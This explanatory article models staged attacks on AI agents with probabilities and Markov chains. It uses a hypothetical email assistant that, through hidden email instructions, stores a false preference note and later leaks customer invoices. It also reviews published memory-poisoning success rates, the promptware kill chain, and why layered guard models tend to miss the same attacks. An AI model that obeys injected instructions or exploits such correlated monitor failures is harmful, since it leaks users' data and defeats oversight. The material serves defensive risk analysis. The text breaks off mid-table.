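# Quantitative Models of Multi-Stage Compromise of Deployed AI Systems

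## Staged attacks on AI systems and what a model of them should tell us

A staged attack must complete several intermediate steps to reach its goal. Security engineers have long described intrusions into ordinary computer networks this way, and the description now also fits many attacks on deployed AI systems, especially agents. Agents are programs built around a large language model that read outside content and act through tools such as a mail client, a browser or a code interpreter. A quantitative model of a staged attack assigns probabilities, and sometimes durations, to the steps, so that a defender can estimate how likely the attack is to succeed and decide where to interrupt it.

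Attackers usually get in through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that an AI system reads while working for someone else. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also calls this agent hijacking, and gives stealing a user's sensitive data and running malicious code as examples of the harm. The attacker needs no account on the system and no contact with its user beyond a web page, document or email that the agent will eventually read.

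### An email assistant, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a small firm gives an employee an email assistant that reads her inbox, keeps a file of notes about her preferences and contacts, and can search old mail and send new mail. On Monday an outsider sends her a message containing hidden instructions. While the message is unread, the assistant is unchanged and its state is *clean*. When she asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant loads the message into its context window (the text from which a language model produces its next output), and its state becomes *injected*.

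The assistant might only summarise the message. This time it also writes in its notes that she wants copies of customer invoices sent to an outside address. The conversation ends and its context disappears, but the note stays, so the state is now *persistent*. On Thursday she asks the assistant to file the week's invoices. It reads the note and calls the send-mail tool with the attacker's address, which is *tool control*. The case ends in *harm* if the mail goes out, because customer data have then leaked, and in *detected* if she or a monitoring program finds and deletes the note first.

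| State | What is true of the assistant |
|---|---|
| Clean | No hostile text in its context or its notes |
| Injected | Hostile text in the current context only |
| Persistent | Hostile text in the notes, where it outlasts the conversation |
| Tool control | A tool call that serves the attacker is under way, with no damage yet |
| Harm | Customer data have left the firm |
| Detected | Someone or something has found the attack and removed it |

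Each row is a compromise state, which describes how far the attacker has got. A move from one state to another is a transition. "Harm" and "detected" are absorbing states, which means the model never leaves them. A model of whether data leaks can stop at the leak, even though a real firm can discover the leak afterwards.

The Monday-to-Thursday story is only one route through the table. If the assistant ignores the hidden text and the conversation ends, the state goes from injected back to clean. The assistant might also send the invoices during the Monday conversation, without saving a note or entering the persistent state. If a mail filter blocks Thursday's message and no one finds the note, the state returns to persistent, and the attacker gets another chance the next time invoices come up. The state describes the assistant together with its notes, so it is still persistent on Tuesday,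 in a fresh conversation about train times, although nothing looks wrong.

Researchers have built attacks that closely resemble the invented case. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of long-running attacks on agents, includes a scenario in which an agent reads an email, stores hidden text from it as a user preference and later leaks sensitive data. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), agents with long-term memory tend to retain every interaction, so the storing step requires no unusual design flaw. The nearest match is MemGhost, a research tool that writes such emails automatically. According to The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026), its makers counted a full success only if the agent stored a false note, did not mention it in its reply and gave altered answers in a later session. On 56 test cases, with the agents running in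 the background, the attack fully succeeded in 87.5% of runs against the open-source agent OpenClaw on GPT-5.4 and in 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit on Sonnet 4.6. The tests began with the email already in an inbox that the agent reads, so the figures don't account for spam filtering. The tests also ended at an altered answer, which in the invented case would fall short of harm.

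### What is different about an AI target

Much of the mathematics for staged attacks comes from network security, but an AI agent differs from a server in ways that affect the mathematics. One difference is that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a web form passes hostile text to a database as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by using queries that keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. He thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fully fixed, and he recommends ordinary, non-AI controls on what the system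 may do.

A defender of the email assistant can make the move from clean to injected rarer, but should not count on a patch to reduce its probability to zero. Moves nearer the end can be blocked completely. For example, if the mail tool cannot send to outside addresses, that route from tool control to harm is closed, whatever the model outputs.

Responses are also random. A language model usually samples its output, and an agent strings many outputs together, so a small early difference can lead to a different outcome. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) notes that the same agent with the same task can produce a secure solution in one run and a vulnerable one in the next. The same email may therefore compromise an assistant in one run and fail in another, even if the software hasn't changed. Most of the numbers available for modeling staged attacks are attack success rates,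 meaning the share of attempts, under stated conditions, that reach a stated goal. Measuring these rates adds more noise, because researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an attack worked. *The Great Pretender* (2026), on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce what its training taught it to refuse), warns that a success rate of 70% in one paper might come out at 50% or 85% in a replication, purely because of random seeds and inconsistent judges.

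Then there is memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of poisoning through agent memory, gives a compact formal account of how it links one session to the next. Write $x_t$ for the user's request in session $t$ and $M_{t-1}$ for the memory that the previous session left behind. What the agent recalls at the start of session $t$ is

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $\rho$ is whatever retrieval mechanism the memory system uses. The attacker in this set-up controls what an outside tool returns and touches neither the user's requests nor later tool results. Influence on later sessions has to travel through $M$.

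The formula also shows that a poisoned memory has no effect until it is retrieved, and retrieval depends on $x_t$, what the user asks. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on tasks in which the agent had to act, with a separate model choosing which memories to load. The separate model retrieved the planted memory in 94–98% of cases when the later request was close to it in topic, and in 13–18% when the request was unrelated. The time the email assistant spends in the persistent state therefore depends heavily on how often invoices come up. *Zombie Agents* (2026) reports that truncation, summarisation and retrieval ranking often fail to remove malicious instructions once an agent has stored them, so waiting does not reliably clean the memory.

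### The promptware kill chain

The best-known list of stages for such attacks appeared in January 2026, when Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, proposed treating these prompts as a kind of malware. "Kill chain" is a borrowed term from network defence for the sequence of steps that an intruder has to complete. Their first version had five stages. The February revision, by Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) with all three original authors on board, has seven:

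1. Initial access: the hostile text enters the model's context through prompt injection.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak gets the model past its trained refusals.
3. Reconnaissance: the injected text has the model report what files, tools and data are within reach.
4. Persistence: the text lodges in memory or in a data store that the system searches.
5. Command and control: the compromised system keeps fetching fresh instructions from the attacker.
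6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other users, agents or applications.
7. Actions on objective: the theft, fraud or other damage that the attacker wanted.

The seven stages are numbered, but the authors caution that an attack can skip stages, merge them or run several at once. An attacker who already knows the target application doesn't need reconnaissance, and one hidden message can carry both the injection and the jailbreak. The only strict dependency the authors name among the middle stages is that command and control needs persistence first. The attack on the email assistant skips several stages. It involves no reconnaissance, remote control or spread, and the attacker may have no refusal to overcome because the assistant already has permission to send mail. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) calls this situation "capability abuse" and distinguishes it from jailbreaking.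 The example's tool-control state doesn't match any single one of the seven stages.

Nassi and colleagues then coded 36 published incidents and studies, dated February 2023 to January 2026, by the number of stages each one covered:

| Period | Cases | 2 stages | 3 stages | 4 stages | 5 stages | Share with 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 58% |
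| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 71% |

No case covered more than five stages. The counts give 22 cases with four or more stages, while the paper's abstract gives "at least twenty-one". Persistence lengthened the chains the most, appearing in none of the 2023 cases and in 12 of the 21 most recent ones. Command and control through prompts alone appeared only twice.

The growth is real in that researchers now demonstrate attacks that nobody had demonstrated in 2023, but it is weaker evidence about what attackers usually do. The baseline is only three cases, many of the 36 are demonstrations by security researchers who had an incentive to show something new, and products gained memory and tools over the same years, which made longer chains possible. The sample also favors attacks that worked, since an injection that an assistant ignored would rarely be published, so 22 out of 36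 cannot be used as the probability that an attack reaches a fourth stage.

### Why a list of stages is not yet a model

Other lists divide attacks into different stages. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* uses five (recon, poison, hijack, persist, impact) and a loop through which an attacker can repeat or extend the attack. Reconnaissance comes first in this list because it means studying the target beforehand. In the promptware list, it comes third and happens inside the compromised system. Both lists are sensible, and either will help an engineer look for places where a design could stop an attack. Neither contains numbers, so they cannot conflict over how often attacks succeed.

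Turning a list of attack stages into a quantitative model requires defining the states, the possible moves between them, the length of a step and the probability of each move. The states must cover every situation the system can be in. Most stage lists have no entry for "the assistant ignored it" or "someone noticed", and without such states an attack in the model can only advance. The possible moves must include shortcuts and returns to earlier states. The step must be defined because a 10% chance per message is different from a 10% chance per day. Each move then needs a transition probability, which is the chance of making that move in one step. The model must also specify whether this probability can depend only on the present state or also on the route taken, the time elapsed and the attacker's skill.

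*ChainWatch* (2026) proposes a detector for multi-step attacks on tool-using agents. It assigns each tool call to one of six kill-chain stages using a hidden Markov model, which infers the stage from visible features of the calls because the stage cannot be observed directly. The model has a full table of transition probabilities, in which forward moves are more likely than backward ones and jumps of more than two stages are unlikely. The paper describes these values as "design choices", to be replaced by estimates once labelled data exist. Until then, although the model is quantitative in form, a forecast from it would rest on its designers' judgement.

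### The three quantities wanted

A defender wants such a model mainly to estimate how likely an attack is to eventually cause harm, how much time or effort that would take, and how much a given defence would change either estimate.

The chance of harm builds on conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}.$$

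Suppose 100 hostile messages reach copies of the email assistant. In 40 cases the assistant stores a note, and in 10 of those it later makes a tool call for the attacker. The probability of tool control given a stored note is 10/40, or 25%. The probability that a message leads to both is 10/100, or 10%. Published figures are easy to misread when they omit the condition.

In a real case from Pulipaka and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the planted memory in 60% of related requests on tasks where the agent had to act, given that the memory was in its context. But when a separate memory manager did the writing, the attack got the false memory stored in only 5.5% of attempts, and an attack that depends on the stored memory cannot succeed more often than that. Across all six models, the end-to-end rate for related requests on these tasks ranged from 3.0% to 66.0%, compared with 60–89% for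 the last step alone. The MemGhost figures are also conditional, since they assume delivery to the inbox.

The basic concept for modeling time and effort is the hazard, which is the chance that an event happens at the next attempt or moment, given that it has not happened yet. If 1,000 assistants each handle a mailbox that receives one hostile message a week, an attacker might compromise 200 assistants in the first week, 160 of the remaining 800 in the second, and 128 of the remaining 640 in the third, for a total of 488. The hazard is 20% in every week, and the weekly count falls only because fewer uncompromised assistants remain.

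The number of attempts can matter more than the chance that any one of them succeeds. Nassi and colleagues list the case of Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024, an attacker extracted about $47,000 from it on the 482nd attempt. One success in 482 attempts is an average of about 0.2%, which would look excellent in a security test, yet the attacker still emptied the wallet. Treating that average as a constant hazard assumes that the last attempt was no more likely to succeed than the first.

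The effect of a defence is the number with the most direct practical use. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) splits an attack on agent memory into phases and gives each a success probability, so that security architects can put their effort where it most reduces the attack's overall chance of success. Finding that reduction requires comparing two whole models, one with the defence and one without. For example, a filter that halves the number of poisoned notes does not halve the leaks if the email assistant can also send the invoices in the same conversation in which it reads the hostile message.

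The comparison also depends on whether the attacker adapts to the defence. With no defence, Pulipaka and colleagues planted false memories about user preferences and assistant behaviour in Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in 95.0% of attempts. An automatically optimised warning in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) cut that to 6.2%. When they reran their attack search with access to the defended prompt, the rate rose to 64.6%. The warning therefore lowered the success rate by 89 percentage points against an attacker who didn't adapt, but by only 30 against one who did.

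## Multiplying stage probabilities, and when dependence breaks the product

The simplest quantitative model of a staged attack multiplies one probability per stage. Write $S_1, \dots, S_k$ for success at each of $k$ stages. The chance that an attack passes all of them is

$$P(S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_k) = P(S_1)\,P(S_2 \mid S_1)\cdots P(S_k \mid S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_{k-1}).$$

This is the chain rule of probability. It follows from applying the definition of conditional probability repeatedly, so it holds for every attack, however the stages affect one another. Each factor after the first is calculated only over the attempts that passed every earlier stage.

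Many calculations use a similar product, $P(S_1)P(S_2)\cdots P(S_k)$, where each factor is a stage's success rate over all attempts. This product is generally correct only if the stages are independent, meaning that success at some stages doesn't change the chances at the others. In the email-assistant example, 40 of 100 hostile messages led to a stored note, and 10 of those 40 led to a tool call. Suppose that 2 of the other 60 messages also led to a tool call, without a note. Tool calls then follow 12% of all messages, and multiplying 12% by 40% gives 4.8% for "note and tool call", less than half the true 10%. The estimate is too low because a tool call is much more likely after a stored note (25%) than across all messages (12%).

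The memory-poisoning tests by Pulipaka and colleagues come close to measuring the conditional probabilities that the chain rule requires. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a related request, the rates were 5.5% for storing a planted memory, 94–98% for retrieving it and 60% for following it, which multiply to about 3%. This estimate assumes that the 60% rate holds for the few memories that get past the memory manager. If only the blandest ones do, the model might follow them more or less often than it follows planted memories in general.

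### Two published products

*Fortifying the Agentic Web* models the phases of logic-layer prompt control injection, in which hostile instructions stay in an agent's memory until an event triggers them. The model multiplies five probabilities: that the attacker gets the payload into memory, that the payload survives there, that the trigger occurs, that the payload runs, and that the attack escapes detection.

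This formula can be read as either the chain rule or a product of independent probabilities, depending on how one interprets the factors. The execution factor is conditional, since it is the chance that the payload runs successfully "when triggered". The evasion factor is the chance of avoiding detection, but the paper doesn't specify which attacks it covers. The paper assigns no values to the five factors, and it gives the injection factor only as an unspecified function of the payload's sophistication, the strength of input filtering and the controls on memory access.

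The same paper explicitly assumes independence in a theorem about defences. If $\epsilon$ is the attack's success rate without defences and $d_i$ is the chance that layer $i$ detects it, then with $k$ independent layers the success rate is at most $\epsilon\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-d_i)$. The proof adds one layer at a time and multiplies by that layer's miss rate, which is valid when the layers are independent. But the paper has no measurements showing that its own layers are independent. If they tend to miss the same attacks, the true success rate can be far above the bound.

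*Logic layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (2025) describes about 1,700 tests of this class of attack on five models and gives 43% as the overall rate at which the models executed the malicious logic. That figure is the unweighted average of five rates that range from 15% to 71%, so the smallest test set, with 96 cases, counts as much as those with about 400. Pooling the cases gives 646 out of 1,701, or 38%. The tests recorded only the final outcome. A rate of 43% could come from five stages that each succeed about 84% of the time, or from four that always succeed and one that succeeds 43% of the time. A defender would want to know which, because in the second case only one stage stops any attacks.

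Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging AI and Software Security*, condition their factors explicitly. For a chain of attacks $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$, they write

$$\text{ASR} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(\alpha_i \mid \sigma_{i-1}),$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and $\sigma_{i-1}$ is the state of the system after stage $i-1$. This agrees with the chain rule as long as the state includes everything about the earlier stages that affects the next one. It is the better formula, since it allows an early success, such as switching off input validation, to make a later stage easier.

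Gasmi and colleagues ran 3,250 attack scenarios on seven older models and measured end-to-end success for chains of different lengths, but they did not report the conditional factors. In one set-up, where the models called tools through Microsoft's Azure service, success rose from 35% for one-step chains to 95% for five-step chains. In another, on Amazon's cloud with tools on separate servers, it rose from 51% to 91%.

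These results cannot come from adding stages to the same attack. Each added stage multiplies the success rate by a probability of at most 1, so a five-step chain can succeed no more often than its own first step. The longer chains must have been different attacks with easier first steps, or their success criterion must have been looser. For example, a longer chain may have given the attacker more places at which something could count as a success. Five independent chances of 35% would produce at least one success 88% of the time, which is not far from the 95% observed. The paper's data don't show which explanation is right, but they make it unsafe to treat the 95% as a product of five stage probabilities or to estimate an average stage probability from it.

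### What the separate rates can tell us

Often a defender has only the separate, unconditional rates $p_1, \dots, p_k$. These still limit the answer:

$$\max\left(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i - (k-1)\right) \le P(\text{all } k) \le \min_i p_i.$$

The upper limit holds because an attack that passes every stage has passed the hardest one. The lower limit holds because the share of attempts that fail at some stage cannot exceed the sum of the failure rates $1-p_i$, so at least the remainder must pass every stage. If three stages succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the joint rate is between 40% and 70%, and it is 50.4% if the stages are independent.

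For good safeguards, the range is much wider in relative terms. Each safeguard is a stage that an attack passes when the safeguard misses it. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, all three miss $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of attacks. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the combined rate is 10%, which is 100 times the independent rate, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. If no attack gets past all three, the combined rate is zero.

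A small shared weakness is enough to move the answer a long way from 10. Suppose that 2% of attacks use a trick that defeats all three safeguards, and that the safeguards miss the remaining 98% independently, at a rate $q$. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, so

$$0.02 + 0.98q = 0.10, \qquad q \approx 0.0816,$$

$$P(\text{all three miss}) = 0.02 + 0.98q^3 \approx 0.0205.$$

The combined miss rate is about 2.05%, roughly 20 times what it would be if the safeguards failed independently, and almost all of it comes from the shared trick. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would lower it only to about 2.00%. If the defender instead fixed the shared weakness, so that all three safeguards caught the trick as often as any other attack, the combined rate would drop to 0.05%. Testing each safeguard alone would show only a small improvement, from a 10% miss rate to 8.2%.

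Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure. They often summarise it with a beta factor, the chance that a cause which disables one component also disables the others. In the example, it is 0.02/0.10, or 20%.

### Why an agent and its guard may fail together

A common design places a guard, often another language model, between an agent and its tools. The guard is meant to detect the bad tool call when the agent obeys a hostile instruction. It matters only for attacks that have already fooled the agent, so the chain rule should use its miss rate among those attacks rather than over all test attacks. That rate will be higher than the overall one if whatever fools the agent also tends to fool the guard.

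An agent and its guard are likely to fail on the same attacks when they use similar models. They may share a base model, a developer or much of their training text, and both have to interpret language that the attacker may have written. A disguise that makes a transfer look like routine office work to the agent can have the same effect on the guard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Telugu written in another script. If the input classifier cannot parse it, the output classifier can't either, so multiplying miss rates measured in English does not give the combined miss rate for an Indian deployment. The book's code also multiplies miss rates, but it marks that line as an independence assumption and calculates each class of attack separately. This helps because a layer that stops 98% of unauthorised retrieval may not stop any other kind of attack.

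For two safeguards facing the same inputs, there is an exact formula for the effect of dependence. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write it as

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \phi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\phi$ is the correlation between the two safeguards' misses. With two 10% miss rates and $\phi = 0.43$, the joint rate is 4.9% instead of 1%. The formula covers pairs only. For three or more safeguards, the pairwise correlations no longer fix the joint rate.

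The most direct measurement for agents comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026), which tested five guards on 1,119 labelled agent actions. A guard should have blocked 560 of them. One guard was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of guards | Solo miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Joint rate observed |
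|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate. If "send to a human" counts as a miss, any two judges were equivalent to between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, all four judges together to 1.65, and the rules plus one judge to between 1.86 and 2.09. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Pairing a DeepSeek judge with one of the others gave 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as two judges from one company.

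The results also suggest that a safeguard's accuracy in isolation is a poor measure of what it adds to other safeguards. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed, because the judges were already catching nearly all of the same cases.

Yang does not claim that rules and judges are independent. The tests found no sign of dependence but were too imprecise to rule it out. On a set of actions from areas that the rules did not target, the rule layer missed 52.9%, so even if the layers were independent, the rules would have let through about half of the actions the judge missed. The actions were also fixed in advance. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, then concentrate on the judge.

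Guards' failures can be correlated even without shared weaknesses, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose three guards each miss 1% of easy attacks and 19% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each guard misses 10% of attacks overall, so multiplying the overall rates would give a 0.1% chance that an attack gets past all three. Even if the guards fail independently within each group, the actual chance is 0.34%, more than three times as high.

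Difficulty seems to account for a good deal of the correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards for a chatbot, one at a time, and recorded which of 100 harmful requests got past each. The average correlation was 0.585 among the 15 pairs that didn't include the strongest safeguard. But two independent runs of the same attack against a model with no safeguards correlated at 0.620, so most of the apparent overlap was present without any defence. Controlling for how easily the bare model complied with each request removed 71% of the average correlation. Yang's estimates of the share due to difficulty range from 32% to 62%, depending on the measure and on whether escalation counts as a miss. The source of the correlation makes no difference to predicting how often a stack fails, but it matters for deciding what to fix, since swapping one guard for a different design will not help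 with attacks that are hard for every design.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also warn against comparing correlations from different kinds of test. When they attacked safeguards one at a time, the prompt that beat one was usually not the prompt that beat another. Such a test shows that the same harmful request can get past both safeguards, perhaps in different wordings, but the formula for two safeguards requires both to receive the same wording. Attacking the assembled stack is a third kind of test, because one layer can change what the next receives. Attacks on the whole stack succeeded more often than estimated from the separate tests in every comparison precise enough to tell. The stack also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% estimated from the separate tests. The target models date from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current products, but the gap between separate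 and combined tests would be worth checking for in any stack.

Less direct evidence from outside security also suggests that models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better guards may therefore not be more independent. However, the joint miss rate depends on how often both models are wrong, not on how often they choose the same wrong answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. Across 568 forecasting questions, it found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude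 and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters.

The effect of correlated failures also depends on how a system combines its guards. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. A system in which any guard can block an action is more like the "at least one" case than the vote. All 15 models were still wrong on 1.6% of questions, far more than the 0.003% expected from independent models that were each wrong half the time. Letting any guard block an action also means that each guard's false alarms block legitimate work.

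These studies compare guards with other guards, or models answering the same questions. None tests a working agent with its own guard, so in most deployments the probability that the guard misses an attack that has already fooled the agent is still inferred, not measured. A team can measure it by collecting the attacks that succeed against the unguarded agent and running the guard on them.

### Several routes to the same harm

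A product of stage probabilities covers only one route to compromise. The email assistant can leak invoices in the conversation where it reads the hostile message, or later, through a stored note. Security analysts have three standard ways to diagram such alternative routes and calculate their probabilities.

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it into smaller steps. An AND node needs all the steps below it, while an OR node needs at least one. If the steps are independent, the calculation runs from the bottom up: multiply the probabilities at an AND node, and at an OR node subtract from 1 the chance that every branch fails. Here is a small tree for a version of the assistant with new, invented probabilities and a check on outgoing mail:

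| Node | Type | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant tries to send the invoices at once | Step | Given | 10% |
| Assistant stores the note | Step | Given | 20% |
| Assistant later acts on a stored note | Step | Given | 50% |
| Note route | AND | 0.20 × 0.50 | 10% |
| Assistant tries to send by either route | OR | 1 − (0.90 × 0.90) | 19% |
| Mail check misses the message | Step | Given | 50% |
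| **Invoices leak** | AND | 0.19 × 0.50 | **9.5%** |

The tree is easy to read and shows at once that the mail check covers both routes. Its weakness is that it assumes the attacker's actions are independent. In *A Stochastic Framework for Quantitative Analysis of Attack-Defense Trees*, Jhawar, Lounis and Mauw call this assumption very strong and unrealistic in practice, because the actions in an attack usually depend on one another. Their trees also include defensive steps and a sequential AND, which requires the attacker's steps to happen in a set order.

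An attack graph draws the attacker's possible positions as points and the moves between them as arrows. For the assistant, two routes lead from "hostile message obeyed" to the attempt to send, one direct and one through "note stored". Their shared starting point changes the result. Suppose the message's wording works on the assistant 20% of the time, and nothing happens otherwise. When it works, the assistant always stores the note, has a 50% chance of trying to send at once, and has a separate 50% chance of acting on the note later. Every step probability in the tree is still correct, but the chance of at least one attempt to send is $0.20 \times (1 - 0.5^2)$, or 15%, and the chance of a leak is 7.5%. The tree overstated the danger because its two routes tend to fail together.

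A Bayesian network represents dependence more generally. Each uncertain fact is a variable, with arrows from the variables that influence it and a table giving its probability for every combination of their values. The network can therefore link the wording to the mail check. Suppose the check uses a similar language model and misses the message 90% of the time when the wording works on the assistant, but 40% of the time otherwise. The check's overall miss rate is still $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.4$, or 50%, but the chance of a leak rises to $0.15 \times 0.90$, or 13.5%.

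The same separate rates have given 9.5%, 7.5% and 13.5%. Whether the independent calculation is too optimistic or too pessimistic depends on where in the tree the dependence is. Positive dependence between an attack step and the safeguard meant to stop it helps the attacker, but positive dependence between two alternative routes helps the defender, because a message that fails by one route will probably fail by the other.

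The price of a Bayesian network is the number of probabilities that someone has to supply. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no influences needs a table of 32 rows, and in most deployments nobody has data for more than a few of them. All three methods also have trouble with attacks that unfold over days, like the one in the email example:

| Method | Order of steps | Retries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
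| Attack tree | Absent from an ordinary AND; a sequential AND adds it | Absent, since each step succeeds or fails once | Absent from the basic calculation |
| Attack graph | Shown by the arrows | Need loops, which many attack graphs exclude | Absent unless the arrows carry durations |
| Bayesian network | Arrows show influence, which need not match the order of events | Need a new copy of the variables for each attempt | Needs a new copy of the variables for each time step |

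Trees omit retries and time, so even an input as simple as a 10% chance could mean per message or per month. Defences also take time. Jhawar and colleagues note that many earlier models deleted an attack step as soon as they included a defence against it, as though every defence worked instantly and completely, which is not true of a rule that staff must change their passwords regularly. Bayesian networks can include such delays, but Jhawar and colleagues object that this requires a table for each action at each instant, which is slow to build and easy to get wrong for a large tree. They instead translate the tree into a continuous-time Markov chain, in which states record what the attacker has achieved so far, each move has a rate, and a defence can undo an attacker's step after a delay.

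## Absorbing Markov chains: the standard model worked through

A Markov chain can include the retries, loops and delays that attack trees leave out. It consists of a set of states and the transition probabilities between them, which depend only on the present state. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* defines a chain as absorbing if it has at least one absorbing state and can reach one from every other state, possibly in several steps. The other states are transient. An attack can move among the transient states for a long time, but if the number of states is finite, it eventually reaches an absorbing one, such as "harm" or "detected", with probability 1.

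### The email assistant as a chain

The table below gives invented probabilities for the email assistant. One step is one request from the employee, and each row lists where the attack may be after the next request.

| From | Injected | Persistent | Tool control | Harm | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Persistent | 0 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Tool control | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

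Each row adds up to 1. The 0.7 in the second row covers requests unrelated to invoices, which leave the note in the file and have no other effect. The chain has no "clean" state because it starts once the hostile message is in the context. To keep the arithmetic short, it also leaves out some moves that a real assistant could make, such as sending the invoices without first storing a note.

The calculation splits the table into two matrices. $Q$ holds the moves among transient states, and $R$ holds the exits to harm (first column) and detection (second column):

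$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.3&0\\0&0.7&0.25\\0&0&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.2\\0&0.05\\0.4&0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $Q$ by itself gives the probabilities after two steps. For example, an attack that starts in "injected" can be in "persistent" two steps later by waiting and then moving ($0.5\times0.3$) or by moving and then waiting ($0.3\times0.7$). The total probability is 0.36. In general, $Q^n$ gives the chance of being in each transient state after $n$ steps.

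Adding these chances over all steps gives the average number of steps that the attack spends in each state, including the starting one. The sum has a closed form, just as $1+q+q^2+\cdots=1/(1-q)$ for an ordinary number $q$ between 0 and 1:

$$N=I+Q+Q^2+\cdots=(I-Q)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&0.83\\0&3.33&1.39\\0&0&1.67\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $N$ is the fundamental matrix. The rows of $N$ are starting states and its columns are the states visited. An attack that starts in "injected" spends an average of 2 steps there, 2 in "persistent" and 0.83 in "tool control". The average for "persistent" includes attacks that never store a note. An attack that leaves "injected" goes to "persistent" with probability 0.3/0.5, so 60% of attacks store a note, and those attacks spend an average of 3.33 steps in "persistent".

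The sum of the first row is the expected time to absorption, 4.83 steps. To get the chance of each ending, multiply the average number of steps in each state by the chance of exiting from it:

$$B=NR=\begin{pmatrix}0.33&0.67\\0.56&0.44\\0.67&0.33\end{pmatrix}.$$

From "injected", the attack ends in harm with probability 1/3 and in detection with probability 2/3. If someone learns that a hostile note is already in the file, the second row applies, and the chance of harm is 56%, up from 33%, unless they delete the note.

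The chain rule gives the same answer here. The attack passes its three stages with probabilities 0.3/0.5, 0.25/0.30 and 0.4/0.6, and their product is 1/3. The matrices become worthwhile when the attack can go backwards. For example, a mail filter might sometimes block the message without anyone finding the note. In the new third row, the attack stays in "tool control" with probability 0.2 and returns to "persistent" with probability 0.2, while the chances of harm and detection in each step are unchanged. This loop creates infinitely many routes to harm, and inverting the new matrix accounts for all of them at once. The chance of harm is now 31.6% and the expected time is 5.32 steps. Harm is slightly less likely because each return gives the defender another chance to find the note.

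### How long the defender has

The expected time of 4.83 steps averages over attacks that end in harm and attacks that end in detection, so it is not the time available to stop a leak. In the original one-way chain, an attack that ends in harm must pass through all three states, which takes $2+3.33+1.67=7$ steps on average. An attack that ends in detection takes 3.75 steps on average. A shorter expected time can therefore be an improvement, if it results from the defender catching attacks sooner.

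The powers of $Q$ also give the chance of harm by a deadline. In the original chain, harm is impossible before the third step. Its probability is 3% by step 3, 13% by step 5, 29% by step 10 and 33% in the long run. A weekly review of the assistant's notes would therefore help much more if the employee made five requests a week than if she made fifty.

### Ranking defences

We can estimate the effect of a defence by changing the probabilities it affects and recalculating $B$. For example, if a daily scan of the notes raises detection in "persistent" from 0.05 to 0.15 per step and lowers the chance of staying there from 0.7 to 0.6, the chance of harm falls from 1/3 to 1/4. The next table compares this defence with five alternatives. In the first three rows after the baseline, the chance of staying in the current state falls by the amount that detection rises. In the last three, an attack stays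 in its current state when the defence blocks its move.

| Defence | Chance of harm | Expected steps to either ending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 4.83 |
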